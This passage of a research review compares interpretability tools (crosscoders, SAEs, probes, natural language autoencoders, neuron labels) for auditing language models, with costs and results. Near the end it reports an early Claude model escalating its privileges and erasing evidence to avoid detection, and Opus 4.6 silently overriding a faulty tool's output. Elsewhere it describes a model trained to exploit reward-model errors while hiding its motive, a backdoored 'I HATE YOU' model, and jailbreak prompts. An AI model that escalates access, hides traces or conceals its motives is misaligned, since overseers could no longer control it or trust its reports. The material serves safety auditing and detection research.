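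The team attributes this to competition for space in the dictionary. A shared latent reduces the reconstruction error in two models, so it provides about twice the net benefit of an exclusive one. When a dictionary is too small for all the features, an exclusive latent has to be active on more text to be worth including, often by combining several features. In artificial data with 700 true features, exclusive latents in a dictionary of 1,024 latents were active unusually often. The difference disappeared with 450 features and 4,096 latents.

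Their remedy requires about 10,000 of 250,000 latents to have the same direction in both models, and reduces the sparsity penalty on these to between a tenth and a fifth of the usual level. These latents absorb much of what the models have in common. Most of the remaining exclusive latents then had a single clear meaning. In a comparison with the "I HATE YOU" model, about 90% of them were related to its trained behaviour.

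Other exclusive latents are artefacts of the L1 penalty. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways the penalty can produce them.

The penalty can shrink a direction to zero in a model that does use the feature. It lowers each model's contribution by λ/2, as in the earlier worked example. With λ = 1, a feature that contributes 5.8 to the chat model and 0.4 to the base model is left with contributions of 5.3 and zero, so it wrongly looks exclusive to the chat model.

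The L1 penalty can also split a shared feature into two latents, one for each model. Suppose a feature has a strength of 3 and a direction of length one in both models. The penalty is 3 × (1 + 1) = 6 for a single shared latent and 3 + 3 = 6 for two exclusive latents, so it doesn't favor the shared one. BatchTopK does, because it limits how many latents can be active, and the exclusive pair uses two where the shared latent uses one.

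Minder and colleagues trained L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. In the L1 crosscoder, 3,176 latents appeared exclusive to the chat model, but a test showed that most of them also helped to explain the base model's activations. Most of the latents that appeared exclusive in the BatchTopK crosscoder did not.

The team also took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents that looked most specific to the chat model and added them to the base model's activations. At the start of a reply, adding the more specific half closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, and adding the other half closed 6%. But some of these latents may be existing features that fine-tuning has started to use differently, because a crosscoder doesn't distinguish those from new features.

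Jiralerspong and Bricken reserve a group of latents for each model and prevent it from contributing to the other model. They found a latent in Qwen for agreement with Chinese government positions and one in Llama for claims of American superiority. Steering with these latents changed the models' answers as expected. In artificial data, the design found more of the truly exclusive features than an ordinary crosscoder, but it usually produced more false positives, because a shared feature can end up in a reserved group. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this for safety audits, where missing a real difference is worse than checking a false one.

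### One dictionary for several models

Developers could reuse an existing dictionary's labels if they could attach each new model to it. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) built such a dictionary for four base models with about 1 billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. Each model has its own encoder and set of directions, but a given latent, such as latent 500, is meant to represent the same feature in all four.

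During half of training, combined scores from all the models determine which latents are active, with each model's scores scaled so that the one with the largest activations doesn't dominate. During the other half, only one randomly chosen model's scores are used, so the finished dictionary works with only one model running. Each model's latent strengths are also trained to help reconstruct the other models' activations. On average, the shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance, compared with 83.1% for separate SAEs.

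The team then attached new models without changing the original four or their labels. Explained variance for the new models was between 97% and 101% of that achieved by a separate SAE for each model. The new models included Qwen3.5-2B, which has a partly different architecture, and Hunyuan-1.8B, from a developer whose models played no part in the original training. Each new model still needs a full encoder and decoder to be trained, and the original models have to process the same text to determine which latents should be active. When the team tried a simple linear map into the shared dictionary instead, explained variance fell to between 67% and 69% of a separate SAE's.

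A shared dictionary could reduce the work of labeling latents, but the results are mixed. Ognev and colleagues scored each label's clarity, meaning how well text written to fit the label activates the latent. They wrote one label for each shared latent, and only 17% scored at least 0.9 in any of the four models. Those labels averaged 0.85 across all four, so a label that was good in one model was usually good in the others. Good labels were also rare for the separate SAEs.

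The latents matched less well in their effects than in their clarity. Clarity scores had a correlation of 0.93 between models, but scores for whether changing a latent had the effect its label suggests had a correlation of only 0.37. The experiment covered only small models, English text and one depth in each model.

Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, go further by projecting the activations of several image models into a common space and giving the models the same directions there. Each model also has a private dictionary for features the others lack. The shared dictionary alone explained 54% of the variance, and the shared and private dictionaries together explained 60%. The shared dictionary also explained about half of the variance in CLIP, which was not used in training. These scores are much lower than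 those for the language models, and nobody has yet tested this design on text.

### What has to be redone?

A developer with one SAE of 131,072 latents at each of the 126 sites in Gemma 2 9B has about 16.5 million latents. At the speed Google reported, training all the SAEs from scratch would take eight TPUv3 chips about 128 days. At the earlier prices for Llama 3.1 70B, writing the labels would cost about $3,300, and testing all of them with detection and fuzzing on 100 passages per label would cost about $215,000.

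Suppose the developer uses one latent as an alarm for deception and needs 3,000 honest replies to measure how often it gives false alarms. If a person needs two minutes (a guess) to confirm that a reply is honest, checking all of them takes 100 hours.

| Work | After a fine-tune | New size, same family | Unrelated new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on eight chips | 1 to 13 days | 64 to 90 days | 128 days |
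| Writing labels | only where old ones fail | up to $3,300 | $3,300 |
| Testing labels | $1,600 for a sample, $215,000 for all | $215,000 | $215,000 |
| Checking the alarm | 100 hours | 100 hours, after finding the latent | 100 hours, after finding the latent |

The low estimate for training after a fine-tune assumes that the 160-fold saving on Mistral holds at every site. The high estimate assumes training on a tenth of the original tokens, which was enough to move an SAE between neighbouring layers of Pythia-160M. The estimate for a new model size assumes that stitching saves 30% to 50% and that the smaller model's SAEs already exist. Neither saving has been tested at this scale. An unusually heavy fine-tune, as with the first Gemma 2B, could require training new SAEs from scratch.

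Keeping the old labels saves very little if the developer tests them all again, because writing them was only about 1.5% of the labelling bill. Testing only some of them saves much more. Testing 1,000 latents per site costs about $1,600 and would show roughly what share of the old labels still hold, but not which of the untested latents have bad labels. To find those, the developer could run the same text through the old and new models and retest only the latents whose activity has changed. If a fifth had changed, retesting them would cost about $43,000. This comparison could miss changes in how a latent affects the output, so any latent used for steering needs a new intervention test.

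Reusing an old dictionary saves the least work on manual checks. After a fine-tune, the developer can start from the old deception latent's number, but the new model writes different replies, so a person has to read those too. After a new pretraining run, the developer must find a deception latent in the new dictionary before anyone can check it.

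## Is a new dictionary worth its cost compared with other methods?

A developer who trains a new model from scratch has to repeat most of the work of building a dictionary. A method that takes less work could answer the same questions, depending mainly on whether the developer already knows what to look for.

### Finding concepts nobody thought to look for

The best argument for training a dictionary is that it requires no list of concepts. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that SAEs may be a poor choice for acting on known concepts but are especially powerful for discovering unknown ones. They think most of the negative results on SAEs concern acting on known concepts. Three of the paper's five authors also proposed the atomic theory, which predicts that larger dictionaries recover more features.

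A team can also reuse a dictionary for many later questions. Once it has labelled the latents, it can search for those related to deception today and flattery next month without training anything new, although it still has to check each latent it chooses.

In work published in March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared harmful prompts from one public dataset with harmless prompts from another. They found by accident that one of the latents that best separated the two seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a classifier could have scored well by detecting question marks. The team doubts it would have noticed this with ordinary classifiers alone.

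However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found similar faults without an SAE, by looking at the texts to which an ordinary classifier responded most strongly. Because faults in a dataset don't depend on the model under study, finding them also doesn't require a new dictionary for each release. Smith and colleagues point out that an existing SAE for Gemma 2 could find them before anyone trains a classifier on a larger model.

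### When the target is known

Linear probes and steering vectors need examples of the concept but no dictionary. A probe learns to separate texts that have the concept from texts that lack it. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, and the simplest one is the difference between the average activations on those two sets of texts.

Smith and colleagues compared how well probes and SAEs recognise harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They expected SAEs to do best on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful latents should have fewer accidental patterns to rely on.

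To make the task harder, they combined some harmful prompts with jailbreaks, which are texts designed to make a chatbot comply with requests it would normally refuse. They also turned harmful-looking prompts into harmless ones, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. They trained the classifiers on 4,046 prompts. The final test used 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless rewordings that had not appeared in training.

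Each classifier's score was the chance that it rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on new ones. The best single latent could not fit the training data. Classifiers with about 20 latents fitted it and did well on similar prompts but distinctly worse on the new ones, although the team had predicted the opposite. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

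The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions. On the new prompts, these probes scored 0.048 lower than probes on the original activations. A probe that scores 0.999 ranks about 1 in 1,000 pairs of prompts in the wrong order, while one that scores 0.951 gets about 49 wrong. The SAE had therefore discarded some information about harmful intent.

Smith and colleagues can't tell why the latents did worse. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would work poorly. Or the necessary concepts may exist in Gemma but be missing or distorted in the SAE, and better training might fix that. The comparison also slightly favoured the probes, because the team had used SAE latents to clean the probes' training data.

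Other results mostly agree:

- Smith and colleagues report that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found linear probes better than SAE probes at detecting deception.
- In an Anthropic study of biology-related misuse, SAEs had a slight advantage because the classifier could use each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that probes with a learned attention step could usually match this.
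- For steering, *Methodological disaster zone*, by Chris Potts of Stanford University, recalls that SAEs did worse than even simple baselines on a benchmark called AxBench.

Training an SAE takes far more compute than training a linear probe. At one site in Gemma 2 9B, a probe has 3,585 parameters (one weight for each of an activation's 3,584 numbers, plus an offset), while an SAE with 131,072 latents has about 940 million. If the 4,046 training prompts average 200 tokens (a guess), running them through the model takes about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ operations, and fitting the probe adds almost nothing. Training the SAE on 8 billion tokens takes about 4.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about 3,000 times as many. Using the SAE doesn't save labelled examples, because the team needs them to choose and check a latent.

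### Google DeepMind's change of priorities

Smith and colleagues announced that they would give fundamental SAE research a lower priority, and speculated that the field had invested too much in it. They did not think their own experiment was enough to justify the change, but other groups had also found that SAEs did worse than simpler methods at probing, steering and removing knowledge from models. The team argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find useful tasks where they outperform other methods.

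The team planned to work instead on comparing related models, on models trained to deceive, and on models that reason before they answer. It kept SAEs as a tool for investigating mysterious behaviour, and said that future SAE research should focus on their limitations rather than on small gains in reconstruction. In December 2025 it released Gemma Scope 2, a public set of SAEs with over 1 trillion parameters, though it said it was less excited about new SAE architectures. A public set can be useful even if new designs bring little improvement, because outside researchers can use it without paying for the training.

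Some researchers, including agarriga in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, think the reaction against SAEs is an overcorrection. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, a companion to *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, says it is reasonable to pursue a promising idea for better SAEs, but distinguishes this from believing that current ones are great. Smith and colleagues themselves say that it is extremely hard to tell fundamental flaws from fixable ones.

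Despite these results, there is still a case for using SAEs to find unknown concepts, since nobody can train a probe for a concept they haven't thought of. But SAEs are no longer the only method that works without a list of concepts.

### Describing activations in words

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the numbered dictionary with ordinary English. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models built from copies of the subject model:

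1. The verbalizer receives an activation h in place of one token in a fixed prompt, and writes a short description of it.
2. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the site under study, reads the description and produces a vector ĥ.
3. Training reduces the squared distance between h and ĥ.

The reconstructor can learn by ordinary gradient descent, but the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning because a gradient does not pass through a choice of words. For each activation, the verbalizer writes several descriptions, and training makes those that led to better reconstructions more likely.

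The method rescales every activation to length one, so the error depends only on the angle θ between h and ĥ:

‖h − ĥ‖² = 2(1 − cos θ)

The error is 0 for the correct direction, 2 for a perpendicular one and 4 for the opposite one. The activations (3, 5) and (6, 10) count as identical, so an NLA doesn't need to describe how strong an activation is overall.

Minimizing this error does not require readable text. In early experiments starting from plain copies of the subject model, the verbalizer produced nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on text summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about. This gave an explained variance of 0.3–0.4, which reinforcement learning raised to 0.6–0.8.

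NLAs can lead researchers to explanations that nobody had considered. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply, and even before the prompt contained any plausible hint of it, as if Claude were treating the user as a native Russian speaker. So the team looked for faulty training data and found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not.

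### An audit with NLAs and SAEs

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared NLAs with SAEs directly, using a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained to exploit supposed errors in reward models, which score a chatbot's replies during training. The model was first trained on invented documents about 52 such errors, including a preference for chocolate in recipes. It then learned to act on 47 of them while hiding its motive. An agent based on another Claude model had to discover that motive.

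Agents with an NLA could succeed without seeing any of the training data. SAEs did not reliably improve the success rate in any setting. They had latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for reward-model errors, the idea that connected those habits.

The comparison is somewhat uneven. The team trained both tools on general text without the invented documents, but the NLA started as a copy of the model under investigation, which had been trained on them. In an earlier study of the same deceptive model, agents succeeded with an SAE trained on those documents. The choice of layer also mattered, since NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned specific habits but not reward models. When agents could search only the pretraining data, which contained the documents, they did well without NLAs, and adding NLAs didn't help.

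Still, Peng, Movva and colleagues recommend SAEs for tasks like this one, where the agent doesn't know what it is looking for. But a dictionary trained on general text can lack a latent for the rare idea that matters.

### Can the descriptions be trusted?

An NLA can invent details. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6, where 64% of claims about a text's theme were true, but only 28% of those about named things and 24% of those about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for themes, and trust a claim more if it recurs across several tokens. Researchers can check claims about a text by reading it, but they can't check claims about what the model is thinking that way.

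The same critique tests whether accurate reconstruction requires true descriptions. Its NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B differed only in the text used for the first stage of training. One started from Claude's normal summaries and the other from summaries that Claude had deliberately made false:

| Starting summaries | Explained variance | True claims before reinforcement learning | True claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
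| Normal | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second NLA reconstructed activations almost as well, although more than 99% of its claims were false. This may be because even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that word matters most for reconstruction. The experiment used one small model and a fifth of Anthropic's training documents, and its normal NLA was far less truthful than the one for Opus 4.6. Still, the experiment shows that explained variance is as unreliable for judging NLAs as it is for judging SAEs.

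Another objection is that a verbalizer might only guess at the text the model is reading. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this on models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. Three versions of each model, with the secret words "moon", "ship" and "snow", read identical text containing none of these words. The descriptions named the correct secret word at 12% to 25% of positions and another version's word at no more than 2.8%. Text alone can't explain that difference, so at least part of the description must come from the activation.

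The evidence is less direct for unspoken beliefs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested by describing 50 random tokens from each transcript. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts had a description that indicated this suspicion, and on 7 of those 10, Claude never voiced it. The rate fell or stayed the same when the team made the prompts more realistic. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a critique, accepts that these tests show that some internal state tracks the difference between evaluation and real use. The tests don't show how strongly Claude believes it is being tested, and the method missed some transcripts in which Claude had stated its suspicion.

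Training a natural language autoencoder for longer does not reliably improve its descriptions. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that scores on all their tests with Qwen3-8B improved over the first 100 training steps. After that, the descriptions became worse at revealing which mathematical technique Qwen was using and when a book was written, even though reconstruction kept improving. A short final phase in which a language model rewarded true claims made the descriptions more accurate, but using this reward throughout training made them vague.

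### Reading the neurons directly

Researchers turned to SAEs partly because neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that they misread the evidence. Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire, had helped find some of the original examples, including a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats and cars. Cammarata now argues that this neuron detects a V shape common to both.

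Cammarata proposes that a neuron usually grows from one job into related ones. In a language model, for example, a neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". In a preliminary check of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata warns that these shares depend on how many weak activations one includes and what counts as one job.

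Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), also from Goodfire, followed in November with measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass through the model raised its loss by only 2.9%. They then traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later ones its output affected. Most neurons had either a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest.

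They also had agents write descriptions of neurons and tested these in three ways:

- Given a description, a language model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active on a passage, compared with random text.
- Activations predicted from the description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.
- Agents used the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text.

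The first result is weaker than it looks, because a label that is much too broad can also pass a test against random text, as "stop" did in the earlier example. The other two results are harder to achieve with a vague description. The 2.9% rise in loss may not be small. If ten times the compute lowers loss by about 7%, as in the earlier invented example, the rise is equivalent to losing about 60% of the training compute.

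*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, looks at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but adds "John" for both. In the cases they sampled, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that facts are usually spread over many neurons, but most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

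Critics responded to Cammarata's essay before the November measurements appeared. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Potts called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people so far understand less than 0.01% of a leading model. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to both Goodfire publications, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether the findings hold on text unlike the data tested. This matters for safety because the behaviour that most needs explaining often appears in unfamiliar situations.

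Neurons also cover less of the model than a full set of SAEs, because they describe only what the MLPs compute, while SAEs can also decompose attention outputs and the residual stream. The earlier studies that found neurons nearly as interpretable as SAE or transcoder latents were about MLPs too.

### What each method costs for a new model

None of these methods carries over unchanged to a model trained from a new random start:

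| Method | New training | New labels or descriptions | Examples and checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | a dictionary at each site | one for each latent in use | labelled examples for every chosen latent |
| Linear probe | one small classifier per concept | none | labelled examples for each concept, some reusable |
| Steering vector | none, only new averages | none | reusable pairs of texts, new tests of behaviour |
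| NLA | two language models per layer | new text for every activation read | comparison with the text and with other methods |
| Neurons | none | one for each neuron in use | the same tests as for a latent |

A developer can reuse labelled examples with a new model for some concepts. For example, a request for help with a crime is harmful whichever model receives it, so the developer can run the old prompts through the new model and train a new probe on the resulting activations. To detect deception in a chatbot's own replies, however, the developer needs replies from the new model and new labels for them.

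Training an NLA takes a lot of compute. For one layer of Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning alone took 1.5 days on 16 Nvidia H100 processors, or 576 processor-hours. Training Google's SAE with 131,072 latents for one site in Gemma 2 9B took about a day on eight much slower chips. The comparison is rough because the models differ in size.

An NLA needs no labels in advance, but it uses compute for every activation it describes. The public verbalizers generate about 130 tokens per activation. For Gemma 3 27B, this takes about 7 × 10¹² operations, roughly 2,500 times as many as running the encoder of an SAE with 262,144 latents. Anthropic's NLAs generate about 500 tokens per activation, so describing every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

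Describing fewer token positions reduces this cost. Torrielli and colleagues generated 4.7 million descriptions and trained a simple method to rank positions using only the structure of the chat, such as who is speaking. On three of their four datasets, describing the top-ranked 5% of positions was about 96% as likely to reveal the threat as describing all of them. The most useful positions depend on the threat, so an auditor who doesn't know what to look for may save less.

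Developers can often keep the old NLA after fine-tuning a model. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found little or no loss of quality on lightly fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and two Gemma 3 models. On fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.3 70B, explained variance fell by 0.08 on neutral prompts and 0.31 on prompts related to the fine-tuning. The old NLA was unusable on a version of Qwen trained on over 5.5 trillion more tokens, mostly code. SAEs showed much the same pattern.

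Even an existing NLA may not be the best way to find out what a fine-tune has changed. Blasi Núñez and colleagues asked agents to identify what three fine-tuned models had learned, and graded the answers from 1 to 5. Agents with an NLA averaged 2.67, while those with the Activation Difference Lens, which compares the activations of the base and fine-tuned models and needs no training, averaged 3.55. Agents that could only question the models averaged 1.80.

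Neurons require no additional training, and there are fewer of them than latents. Gemma 2 9B has about 602,000 neurons (14,336 in each of 42 layers), compared with 16.5 million latents in the set priced earlier. At the same Llama 3.1 70B prices, writing one label for each neuron would cost about $120 and testing them all about $7,800, compared with $3,300 and $215,000 for the latents. Separate labels for positive and negative activations would double these costs. Goodfire used agents, which cost more. At the $0.39 to $1.70 that Parkhamchuk and Payne paid per latent, describing every neuron would cost between $235,000 and $1 million.

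### What laboratories used in 2026

Anthropic has described using NLAs before releasing several models, and its *Natural language autoencoders* presents them as part of the testing that checks whether Claude will behave safely. The audit of Opus 4.6 used them to investigate both the Russian replies and a case in which Claude ignored a faulty calculator. The tool returned 492, but Claude reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The NLA descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer beforehand. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then confirmed this with a graph of how SAE features influenced the reply. The audit also used steering vectors to make Claude more or less suspicious that it was being tested.

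Bazzani and Mossing report a more serious case from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview. An early version of the model found a way to gain extra privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence. NLA descriptions described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, researchers used NLAs to find cases in which the model seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its reply mentioned. Bazzani and Mossing say that such audits now commonly use NLAs.

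All these accounts come from Anthropic, so they provide little evidence about practice at other laboratories. Anthropic also still works on SAEs, and its *Circuits Updates* (2026) for June includes preliminary work on SAEs that average activations over a whole turn of a conversation. The audit of Opus 4.6 used NLAs to suggest an explanation and SAE features as a separate check on it.
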